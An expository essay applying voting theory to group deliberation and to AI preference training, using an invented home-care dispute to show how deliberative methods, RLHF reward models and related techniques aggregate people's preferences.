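Assistants might also discourage manipulation by showing people that a false ballot is unlikely to help them. But if only some groups have good software, the others may lose influence without knowing it. The incentive to manipulate could also affect people who rate AI outputs for training, as a later section explains.

An agency that expects voters to use such tools can at least test its rule before collecting ballots. It can run a program on a plausible set of rankings to find which groups would gain by misreporting, how many people each manipulation needs, and what happens if too many or too few join in. If 13 people out of 100 can change the result, the agency should choose another rule.

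## Deliberating before and between votes

A voting rule only combines the rankings people submit. Discussion can change those rankings by giving people new information. It can also produce new proposals or change what people think they disagree about.

In the home-care case, a pilot study might convince some recipients that the system would rarely cut anyone's hours, so that they no longer ranked A last. Counting ballots wouldn't provide that evidence, nor would it add a good proposal that isn't on the list. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a university administrator asking how to spend a campus budget. People suggest a new gym, a new library and a new student centre, but the best plan might combine gym equipment, a remodelled dining hall and scholarships.

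The home-care groups might find something similar. Applicants want a shorter queue and recipients fear losing hours, so the system could decide first awards while only a caseworker could reduce anyone's hours. If all 49 people who ranked A last in the original vote and two of A's supporters preferred this proposal to A, it would beat A 51–49. It could beat B or C with the 65 votes of the applicants and recipients.

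### How a cycle can disappear

In the cyclic version of the case, as in the original, 85 of the 100 voters fit the line A–B–C and the 15 budget staff don't. Suppose a discussion persuades the budget staff that B is the middle course. The 12 who ranked ACB now rank ABC, and the three who ranked CAB now rank CBA.

| Contest | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51–49 | 48–52 |
| B against C | 65–35 | 77–23 |
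| C against A | 52–48 | 52–48 |

B is now the Condorcet winner, although nobody has changed their first choice. A switch by two of the three CAB voters would have been enough, since it gives B a 51–49 win over A. The other 12 voters only increase B's majority over C.

As the first section noted, an odd number of voters can't produce a cycle if their preferences are single-peaked on one line. The Scottish economist Duncan Black, who published this result in 1948, also showed that the Condorcet winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are arranged in the order of their favourites. She and everyone whose favourite is the same or further left prefer her favourite to any proposal on its right, and together they are more than half of the voters. The same argument works for any proposal on its left.

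With 100 voters, the 50th and 51st are both in the middle, and if they share a favourite, it wins in the same way. After the discussion, the 48 supporters of A come first in line and the 29 supporters of B come next, so both middle voters favour B.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small, randomly assigned groups and questioning panels of competing experts. At the end, they answer the original questions again.

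In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues used nine of these polls to test whether discussion brings preferences closer to being single-peaked. The polls had 132 to 343 participants each and covered 13 issues with three to five options. For each issue, they found the line that fitted the most people and recorded the share who fitted it. That share is 0.85 in the home-care case. The share can't fall below two thirds with three options or one third with four, unless some people rank options as tied.

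| Issues | Number | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little public attention: electricity policy in Texas, tax sharing around New Haven | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate attention: broad goals for electricity in Texas | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| Heavy attention: Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The largest increase was on tax sharing, from 0.515 to 0.803. The options for that issue had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. Half the participants in that poll discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax sharing first. In both groups, most or all of the increase on tax sharing came during the part of the weekend when they discussed it, so the briefing materials can't explain much of the increase.

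An index of agreement on first choices fell on nine of the 13 issues, so people didn't simply come to agree. Learning seems to have mattered more. On the ten issues with enough factual questions to test this, the share rose by an average of 0.147 among participants who knew more at the end, and by 0.052 among those who knew less.

These results are limited evidence about cycles. All 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before the discussion, so the polls couldn't show a cycle disappearing. They show that preferences became more ordered in a way that makes cycles less likely. Discussion affected who won more directly, changing the Condorcet winner on eight of the 13 issues.

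The home-care dispute is most like the issues with heavy public attention, because its participants have argued for months and there are only three proposals. The agency should therefore not count on discussion to get everyone to rank the proposals along a single shared dimension. But the cycle is so close that it would break if two people changed their rankings.

### Who defines the middle

The budget staff may have had a good reason to rank B last. B requires the agency to pay for both the system and a caseworker's time on every decision, so it could easily be the most expensive proposal. If the proposals were ordered by cost, C might be in the middle and B at one end.

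Suppose the voters in the cyclic version keep their first choices but all arrange the proposals along the same line. The winner then depends entirely on which line they use.

| Common line | Voters who change their second choice | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A–B–C | 15 | B, by 52–48 over A and 77–23 over C |
| A–C–B | 36 | C, by 52–48 over A and 71–29 over B |
| B–A–C | 49 | A, by 71–29 over B and 77–23 over C |

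None of the three proposals has a majority of first choices, so the one in the middle always wins. Organisers who write the briefing can therefore influence the result without telling anyone what to prefer. Describing the proposals only by how much the machine decides makes B look like the compromise, while beginning with cost may make C look like the compromise instead.

Participants in the deliberative polls did change how they saw the options. The line that fitted the most participants changed on eight of the 13 issues. Texas electric utilities commissioned six of the nine polls, and a company has an interest in how people understand its choices.

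Deliberative polls have safeguards against this, including competing experts and moderators trained not to steer the group. These protect well against one-sided arguments but do less about the list of options or the order in which the briefing presents them. The home-care agency could let each group write its own page of the briefing and describe every proposal by cost, waiting time and risk of error as well as by the machine's role. Fewer voters might then rank the proposals along a single line, and a cycle might survive, but that is still better than removing the cycle by leaving out a consideration that some voters care about.

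### Polarised groups and silent members

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues distinguish several ways a small group can distort its members' views. Members' opinions can become more alike, the group's average can move towards the nearer extreme, or some members can dominate the rest.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, with David Schkade and Reid Hastie, demonstrated the second effect in Colorado in 2005. They had small groups of residents in liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, the Boulder groups were generally further left and the Colorado Springs groups further right.

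James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, argues from real cases in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical* (2025) that discussion can instead reduce polarisation. He is defending his own method, but his claim is compatible with the Colorado findings, because those groups consisted of like-minded people, while a deliberative poll mixes people at random and gives them the other side's arguments. The agency should therefore mix applicants and recipients rather than hold a separate meeting for each group.

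Mixing people doesn't ensure that everyone speaks. Waves, a €1 million British trial of digital tools for public deliberation, has had this problem. The think tank Demos is running it with several partners, first in the London borough of Camden and then in South Staffordshire. The subject in Camden was what people would want if they or a relative needed care, which is close to the invented case.

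More than 1,200 residents answered that question in the first phase. In the second, 41 of them, chosen to reflect the borough's population, discussed the subject in three online sessions. A trained facilitator led part of the conversation, and participants ran the rest themselves, with software nudging anyone who hadn't spoken. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, 83–93% of participants agreed they had opportunities to share their views in the sessions with self-run discussions. But some groups sat in silence at first, and one participant reported that two others barely spoke and seemed nervous. Several people found even 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long.

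The high satisfaction figures are not conclusive, because a nervous person may have had an opportunity to speak and not taken it. Demos is undecided about doing without human facilitators. As of its January 2026 account, the wider public was still commenting on the ideas from the second phase, and the smaller group was due to meet again to reach conclusions.

### Delphi rounds and repeated votes

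Some procedures keep people apart so that no one dominates. The best known is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to combine experts' judgements. The agency could use it to estimate how many urgent cases each proposal would leave unassessed after a year.

1. Each expert privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it.
2. The organiser reports the median, the range of the middle half of the estimates, and the reasons, without names.
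3. Everyone may revise. Experts outside the middle range explain why they differ.
4. The rounds continue for a fixed number or until the estimates hardly change. The last median is the group's answer.

Anonymity lets experts change their minds without embarrassment and keeps them from deferring to the most senior person. But experts may move towards the median simply because it is the median, which makes the group look more certain without making it more accurate. The agency should keep the first estimates, because only those are independent, and check whether later changes came with new reasons. Delphi also suits estimates better than conflicts of interest, because a recipient who learns that the median voter would accept an automated decision gains no reason to want one herself.

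In repeated voting, organisers publish interim results and let people change their ballots until nobody wants to or a fixed number of rounds has passed. In the earlier approval example, the winner changed from C to B to A over repeated counts, so the result depended on when the agency stopped the voting.

In another version, a person drawn at random proposes an alternative to the current proposal and everyone votes between the two. Suppose the voters in the cyclic home-care example did this, each proposing their favourite. C would replace A, B would replace C, and A would replace B, so the process would never settle. If it were stopped suddenly after many rounds, A would be in place 44% of the time, C 35% and B 21%. B does worst because A, the only alternative that beats it, has the most people ready to propose it. If the budget staff had first come to see B as the middle course, B would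 win as soon as someone proposed it and would then stay in place.

Fain and colleagues observe that research on such procedures has focused on whether they settle on an outcome rather than on whether that outcome makes people better off.

### Bargaining in random pairs

Fain and colleagues propose a procedure with a guarantee about the outcome. It starts with one person's favourite as the provisional decision. In each round, organisers draw two people at random and ask them to agree on an option they both like at least as much as the provisional decision. If they agree, that option becomes the provisional decision for the next pair. If they can't, the provisional decision stands. The process stops after a fixed number of rounds.

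The five people from the previous section want 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 days for appeals. The process starts with a provisional deadline of 90 days. If the first pair want 10 and 30, both gain by moving to 30, but the person who wants 30 has no reason to go lower. If the next pair want 60 and 90, they move the deadline back up to 60. Each time, the result is the median of the pair's two favourites and the provisional deadline they started from.

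A choice between two options shows how good the result is. Let 70 of 100 people want X and 30 want Y. Two people who agree adopt their choice, and two who disagree leave things as they are. If X is the provisional decision with probability q, then after the next pair that probability is

0.7² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × q = 0.49 + 0.42q.

This settles at q = 0.49/0.58, or about 0.845. On average, 36.2% of people are then disappointed (0.845 × 30% + 0.155 × 70%), compared with 30% if X always won. The ratio is about 1.207, and a 70–30 split is close to the worst case.

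Fain and colleagues prove that the expected distortion is at most 1.208 in the long run if the proposals form a median graph, which is a network where any three points have a single median. Lines, trees and grids are examples. The proof assumes that people are less satisfied the further a proposal is from their favourite, and that both members of each pair bargain equally well. Nine rounds are enough to bring the expected distortion below 1.22, so at most 20 people have to take part. Nobody can gain by misreporting their favourite if everyone else reports theirs honestly.

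The guarantee suits deadlines and budgets better than the choice between A, B and C. Preferences on a median graph always produce a Condorcet winner, so the home-care cycle can't arise there. In more general spaces, the bound rises to 3. A recipient who is afraid of losing her care may also bargain badly against a confident member of the budget staff, with nobody else from her group there to help.

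### Small groups that compare two proposals

Through discussion, a group can also learn how strongly its members feel. In the earlier example, A wins the vote by 51–49, although each supporter gains only 1 unit of well-being and each opponent loses 10. Suppose the agency instead draws groups of three at random, and each group picks the proposal that is better for its members in total. One opponent's loss of 10 outweighs the gains of two supporters, so a group picks A only if all three members support it. This happens about 13% of the time, so B wins easily.

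In *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025) turned this idea into a general procedure. Many small random groups each compare two proposals. A majority of the groups decides each pairwise contest, and Copeland's rule then picks the winner. They model voters and proposals as points in a space and rate each proposal by its total distance from all the voters, where a smaller total is better.

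Without discussion, every rule that uses only rankings and no chance has a distortion of at least 3. If groups always choose the better proposal, the procedure guarantees a distortion of at most 2.78 with groups of three, but only 4.41 with pairs, which is no improvement on 3. If groups are instead more likely to choose the better proposal the more strongly their members lean toward it, groups of four guarantee at most 1.91. That is below 2.11, which even rules that use chance can't beat without discussion.

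Limiting each group to two proposals is essential. If groups can choose freely from a long list, each might pick a proposal that is perfect for its members but bad for everyone else, such as an office next to their homes. No rule for combining those picks could then guarantee a distortion below 3. Much larger groups would solve this, but Goel and colleagues cite psychological research in which conformity begins at around five people and conversation gets worse above eight.

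The main weakness is the assumption that groups discover and respect how strongly each member feels. An opponent has to say that she would lose ten hours of help, and the others have to believe her and care. If she stays silent, as some of the Camden residents did, her group will consider only how many people are on each side. People could also exaggerate, though this is harder face to face with someone who knows how care assessments work.

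### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI system that looks for common ground by writing statements that a group can endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five.

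1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts from each person's opinion how he or she would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a clone-independent voting rule (Schulze's, for example) and keeps the best drafts.
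5. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. They privately criticise the winner. The system drafts revisions in the same way, and the participants rank them and choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The participants never talk to one another. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

In 75 of the groups, a sixth member acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. It was usually longer, but it still received more endorsements after the researchers accounted for length. The mediators had training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than an experienced mediator. Critiques improved the statements, with participants choosing the revised version over the first about two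 thirds of the time.

Groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares of members for and against a position grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The 372 people who only read one another's opinions showed no such change. In a preliminary analysis, however, Tessler and colleagues saw similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the mediation may matter more than whether a machine does it.

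The system's statements reflected minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and a text analysis gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Opinion still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The same team repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people, who discussed nine questions over three weeks, and again found more agreement afterwards. This second study left out the expert evidence that a citizens' assembly would normally hear.

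Critics have mostly questioned what these results mean, not whether they are correct. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that the study's rankings show that participants liked the statements, while good deliberation should improve participants' understanding. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the system gives humans a secondary role. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg warn, in a letter summarised in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, that participants may trust the system because they think it is objective, without understanding choices its designers made about ranking and training.

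The first criticism matters most to the agency. All 100 people might endorse a statement that home care should be fast, fair and respectful, but that statement wouldn't determine who sets an applicant's hours. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that maximising endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements. They also explain that the simulated election is fair only if the system predicts everyone's rankings equally well, and that language models may do worse for people who write in non-standard English. The system looks useful for drafting a compromise that people then vote on, but much less suitable as a substitute for the vote.

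The results might not hold as well with hundreds of participants. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well ordinary language models summarized 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. The Habermas Machine may have avoided this problem because it combined only five opinions, or because its designers trained it for the task and added a vote.

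Tessler and colleagues suggest keeping groups small by dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statement produced at each stage. But combining groups in stages can distort the result. If each stage were decided by majority vote, 216 people could prevail over the other 784 by forming a majority of six at six tables in each of six clusters. Seeking common ground reduces this risk compared with majority voting, but the organisers should still assign people to tables at random.

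A small bias in the mediator could also grow. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which repeatedly exchanging opinions through a biased AI system amplifies its bias. This result is theoretical, and Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had moved opinion in their groups. But their participants used the system for a few hours at most, so the study provides little evidence about an agency that uses it for years.

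### Writing the list from people's opinions

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that suits everyone. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) introduced a framework for open-ended questions that applies voting theory to proposals a language model writes, so nobody has to draw up a list of proposals first. Its main application is producing several statements that represent a population's opinions proportionally.

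The method uses a language model to predict how much a given person would agree with a given statement, and to write a new statement that a group of a given size would like as much as possible. If the agency wants four statements from 100 people, each should represent 25 of them.

1. The model looks for the statement that some group of 25 would support most strongly, judging each group by its least enthusiastic member.
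2. The 25 people who like that statement best count as represented, and the method sets them aside.
3. It repeats this with the remaining 75, then 50, then 25.

In the home-care case, the first statement might come from 25 of the 36 applicants and the second from 25 of the 29 recipients. The remaining applicants and the budget staff could share the third, and the caseworkers would be most of the supporters of the fourth. A large group with a common view is therefore guaranteed representation, much as with justified representation in the section on approvals. This mathematical guarantee assumes that the model answers both kinds of question perfectly. In a test on opinions about personalised chatbots, 93 of 100 participants felt mostly or perfectly represented by the method's five statements.

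Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, don't assume that the model's answers are perfect, and their guarantee weakens gradually as the answers get worse. They also limit the total length of the statements instead of fixing their number, because one long statement can otherwise cover several views. Their program, PROSE, worked well on opinions about city improvements and on drug reviews. In both studies, the result still depends on how well a model can infer people's preferences from what they write, so people who write little may be the hardest to represent.

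Four representative statements may contradict one another, so they don't amount to a decision. The agency could use them earlier, to check whether its list of proposals leaves out a view that 25 people share. That would take some power away from whoever writes the list, though the person who words the question and sets the number of statements would still have some.

None of these tools makes taking part much less work. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that participants in AI mediation still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. Simulating the discussion instead could overstate how much people agree. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents agree more than the people they imitate.

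### When to stop and how to decide

*Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) describes a wide consensus among political theorists that democracy requires more than voting. Discussion alone isn't enough either, unless everyone ends up agreeing. Even the procedures in this section that aim for consensus use a vote or some other way to settle the outcome. The Habermas Machine chose its statements with a ranked voting rule and stopped after one round of critiques. Sequential deliberation stops after a set number of pairs.

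Whoever decides when to end deliberation and vote can influence the result. If the agency votes before the budget staff have talked to anyone, it gets a cycle and has to use its rule for cycles to pick a winner. B wins outright if the vote comes after the budget staff have come to see it as the middle course. An organiser who follows these shifts in opinion and calls the vote when they suit him has much the same power as a chair who sets the order of votes.

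Before the discussion begins, the agency should therefore announce the voting rule, the number of sessions and the last day for new proposals. That deadline should be early enough to give people time to discuss the new proposals. The final ballot should be secret, because someone who has spent three sessions with a friendly group may find it hard to disagree with them openly.

It would also help to collect a secret ballot before the first session and publish its totals alongside those from the later vote. If the winner changes, people can ask why voters changed their minds. A new fact about waiting times would be a good reason. If the only explanation is that the briefing presented B as the compromise, the agency should treat B's 52–48 win with suspicion.

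A deadline also protects the people who lose most from delay. While the discussion continues, the 36 applicants wait for care, and anyone who prefers the current system can keep it in place by asking for another meeting.

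## Finding the aggregation rule inside AI preference training

A company that trains a chatbot on people's preferences also has to combine them, and its training method acts as the voting rule even if nobody chose it as one. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a language model that can already write fluent answers.

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt.
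2. Annotators, who may be paid raters or ordinary users, each see two of the answers and pick the better one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every answer a score.
4. Developers train the first model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

The third step combines preferences by giving each answer one score, however much the annotators disagree. The reward model usually has no information about who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, while poorer students lose information they need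 to pay for college.

### Why standard training ranks answers by Borda score

Suppose A, B and C are now three answers that the home-care agency's chatbot could give to one question, and the 100 people rank them as they ranked the three proposals. The standard reward model assumes that the chance of someone preferring X to Y depends only on the gap between their scores, r(X) and r(Y):

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

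In the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance. Each choice an annotator makes adds log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) to the loss, which training minimizes. Here r is a response's score.

At the minimum, no small change to a single score can reduce the loss, so the average win rate the model predicts for each answer must equal that answer's actual average win rate. In the home-care case, the scores at the minimum are about 0.19 for B, 0.03 for A and −0.22 for C.

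| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 46% |
| A over C | 51% | 56% |
| B over C | 65% | 60% |

All three predictions are wrong, but they give each answer the correct average win rate. For example, B's actual win rates are 49% and 65%, its predicted rates are 54% and 60%, and both pairs average 57%.

If we also count each answer as tying with itself, every answer faces the same opponents. Each answer's predicted average win rate then depends on its score in the same way and rises with it, so an answer with a higher actual average must have a higher score. The average win rate is the Borda score, so standard training ranks the answers by Borda and favours B. Ernst Zermelo found the underlying equation in a 1929 paper on tournament results, as Halpern and colleagues recount.

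The last step of training can turn a small lead into near certainty. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^βr, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A weaker penalty for drifting from the original model means a larger β. If the original model wrote A, B and C equally often, the trained one writes B 40% of the time with β = 1 and 82% with β = 10.

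Many developers first replace the annotators' split on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice, treating the minority's choices as noise. An answer's average win rate is then the share of contests it wins, so training follows Copeland's rule and A comes first. In the cyclic version of the case, all three answers tie. This relabeling can therefore change the winner, although it looks like data cleaning.

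### Which answers the annotators compare

B leads on average because of its large win over C, so its lead depends on how often annotators see C. If developers draw both answers in each pair at random and C makes up fewer than one in 15 of the answers drawn, A gets the highest score instead, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

This can happen by accident, as in the earlier example of a model whose 16 drafts include 14 paraphrased versions of A. If the other two drafts are B and C, and people are indifferent between the versions of A, then C is only one answer in 16 and every version of A outscores B.

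Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that adding a near-copy of an answer can substantially change the scores in standard training, however close the copy is. Their remedy weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights.

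They illustrate this with answers as points in a square. Three answers at the corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the last answer is added, the two copies together weigh 0.42, and the other two answers fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. In the home-care case, if the 14 paraphrases together had the same weight as B or C, B would lead again.

The proof that this works assumes that people's preferences change gradually as answers become less alike, and that the data reflect the true split of opinion on every pair. Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test with a language model in place of annotators. The model wrote descriptions of Paris and judged them as three kinds of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest average score on the original data and art the highest after the researchers added near-copies,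 while the weighted version's scores hardly changed.

The test shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does. The remedy also needs a good measure of similarity. "The system decides and you can appeal" and "the system recommends and a caseworker decides" have similar wording, but the home-care dispute is about the difference between them. Developers would need to check that their measure doesn't treat such answers as copies.

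### When everyone agrees and training reverses them

If every voter prefers one proposal to another, Borda always ranks the preferred one higher. Standard preference training guarantees the same if it can set each answer's score independently. A real reward model can't do this, because it has to score answers that weren't in its training data. It calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes others too.

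*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) covers the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Ge and colleagues proved that with a broad class of loss functions, including the standard one, the trained model can score Y above X even when every annotator prefers X. The same methods can also fail to reproduce the majority's choices even when some set of weights would match the majority on every pair.

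*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why with an example that needs only one annotator and a limit on the total size of the weights. Suppose the annotator values an answer at its second feature plus 0.1 times its first.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Value to the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
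| R | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

She ranks them P, R, Q, so she picks P in two of her three choices. P differs from the others almost entirely in the first feature. Putting nearly all the weight on that feature reduces the training loss most, but R then scores below Q, even though she prefers R. With several annotators, no explicit limit on the weights is necessary, because the annotators' disagreements penalize large weights in the same way.

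More flexible reward models don't automatically solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width. They restore unanimity for weighted sums by changing the data so that the comparisons point equally in all directions and the answers in each pair are equally far apart. But training could still contradict a consistent majority.

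Using only majority labels solves the majority problem but not the unanimity one. Ge and colleagues instead propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the answer with the most pairwise wins among those that some set of weights could put there, and it never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers to it. This rule meets both conditions, but developers have to know or estimate the majority's choice on every pair. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical learning method that violates the two conditions less often than standard training does, on both real and artificial data.

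Hundreds of annotators will rarely be unanimous, so these failures matter more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in methods that ask which answer is more helpful, honest or harmless. Such methods could give the higher score to an answer that is worse on all three criteria.

### How much welfare training can lose

Researchers can also compare training methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare a rule delivers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. The parameter η measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. At η = 5, someone who values X at 1 and Y at 0 picks X 99% of the time, while someone whose values for the two answers differ by only 0.1 picks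 the one they value more 62% of the time.

Some loss of average value is unavoidable. Suppose 20 of 100 people value X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80 value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The average value is 0.2 for X and 0.08 for each other answer. But X wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the 20 people who reliably choose it offset the 80 who lean slightly against it. If each person makes only one comparison, nothing in the data distinguishes X from the other answers. When the list of answers is long, any rule will therefore nearly always choose one with 40% of X's average value.

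| Method | Worst-case distortion when η is large | Limit at η = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About η/2 | 2.5 |
| Standard training, which follows Borda | Between about η and a multiple of η² | At most 6.4 |
| Maximal lottery | About η/2 | 2.5 |

None of these limits depends on the number of answers. Without the assumption about how people choose, the worst case for plurality voting grew with the square of that number.

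The table assumes that training can move the chatbot any distance from the original model. When a penalty keeps it close, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with η. This can happen when annotators mostly compare answers with one that the original model almost never writes. The other answers' scores then reflect how they did against that rare answer, and may badly misrepresent how they compare with each other. If developers choose the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing each independently, the distortion may have no limit. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same problem in this analysis.

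These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the outcome can be when the compared answers come from the original model. Their results are still a good reason to compare answers the chatbot is likely to give. Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and the ranking is sensitive to which pairs users see.

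### Nash learning and cycles

Nash learning from human feedback uses a model that predicts what share of people would prefer one answer to another, rather than giving each answer its own score. The goal of training is a chatbot whose answers people would prefer to those of any other chatbot at least half the time, on average. In practice, the chatbot approaches this goal by competing against versions of itself.

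For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty for drifting, the result is the maximal lottery. In the original home-care case, the chatbot would always give answer A. In the cyclic version, it would answer randomly from all three, giving A 83% of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion stays at about η/2 regardless of the original model, the strictness of the penalty or how developers choose pairs. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the method, but adding near-copies can, however close they are. Users may also get different answers to the same question. If a 51–49 majority prefers A, the method chooses A every time, whereas standard training would favour the compromise. A developer who wants answers that few people strongly dislike may reasonably prefer standard training, despite its weaker worst-case guarantee.

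The other argument for Nash learning is that preferences can form cycles, which a single score can't represent because it puts answers in an order. In theory, annotators who are each consistent can produce a cycle when their preferences are combined. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) traces a version of Arrow's impossibility, for decisions based on samples of people and questions, to a cyclic structure in at least one of the questions. Halpern and colleagues discuss cycles among model outputs but don't report how often they occur.

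The cycle rates reported earlier for elections and internet polls may not apply to chatbot answers. Cycles are probably rare for prompts where one answer is plainly better and more common for contested ones, but this is a guess. Developers could measure the rate by having a few dozen people compare every pair of answers to a sample of prompts. Ordinary training data won't show it, because if opinion is evenly split and a different person labels each pair, a quarter of all sets of three answers will look cyclic by chance.

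### Annotators who try to steer the model

Because standard training follows Borda, the 13 applicants who could make A win by burying B can do the same here. Each has to lie about only one comparison, choosing C over B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive but don't measure whether annotators act on it.

Most paid raters probably don't care enough about a chatbot's answers to try to manipulate them, and they see too few pairs to have much effect. Organized users who can submit feedback freely have more reason and opportunity to do so. Majority labels would stop this particular manipulation, but not all manipulation.

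Researchers have tried to encourage honest bidding in learned auctions by penalizing regret, the most that a bidder could have gained by misreporting. Developers might adapt this to preference training. The main weakness, as An and Du (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, is that the training program has to search for the most profitable lie, and if it searches poorly, a system can look safe until someone finds a more profitable one. They list incentive guarantees among the field's open problems.

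Completely preventing strategic voting would require avoiding the conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, for example by limiting what people vote on. If annotators disagree only about how long answers should be, developers can ask each for a preferred length and use the median, as the agency could for its appeal deadline.

### Noise or real disagreement

Developers may object that much of the disagreement in their data is noise. Annotators get tired, misread answers or choose almost at random between two good ones. If so, training estimates a judgement the annotators share, and the worry about whose preferences win is misplaced.

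The objection is partly right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, standard training ranks answers by their average value to people if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. That assumption may be close to true for questions such as which summary is more accurate. It fails for the college grant, where the variation arises because one kind of answer matters a great deal to some people.

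A 51–49 split could come from 100 people who are nearly indifferent or from two firm camps. A simple way to tell which is to show people the same pair again some time later. Nearly indifferent people would repeat their earlier choice only about half the time, while nearly everyone in the firm camps would repeat theirs. If the choices also differ between recipients and applicants, or between countries, fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

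Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a statistical check that doesn't need repeat questions. Their reward model learns a range of scores for each answer, and the check measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves. They tested it on a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the model, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. The lower combined share revealed the conflict, even though the model had no data on which instruction each annotator had followed. The measure can't separate conflicting values from other hidden influences such as inconsistent judgement, so a low figure is a reason to look at the answers with the widest ranges.

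The ranges can also make a chatbot safer. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13% in the best version, while accuracy at recognizing helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%.

### What an auditor should ask

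An auditor needs more than a developer's statement that it "used human feedback" to identify the aggregation rule. The auditor can work out most of the rule from the answers to four questions, and each answer could change the result in the home-care case.

| Question | What could change in the home-care case |
|---|---|
| Who labelled the answers? | Without the 29 recipients, A gets the highest score |
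| Which pairs did they see? | If C is fewer than one in 15 of the answers drawn, A gets the highest score |
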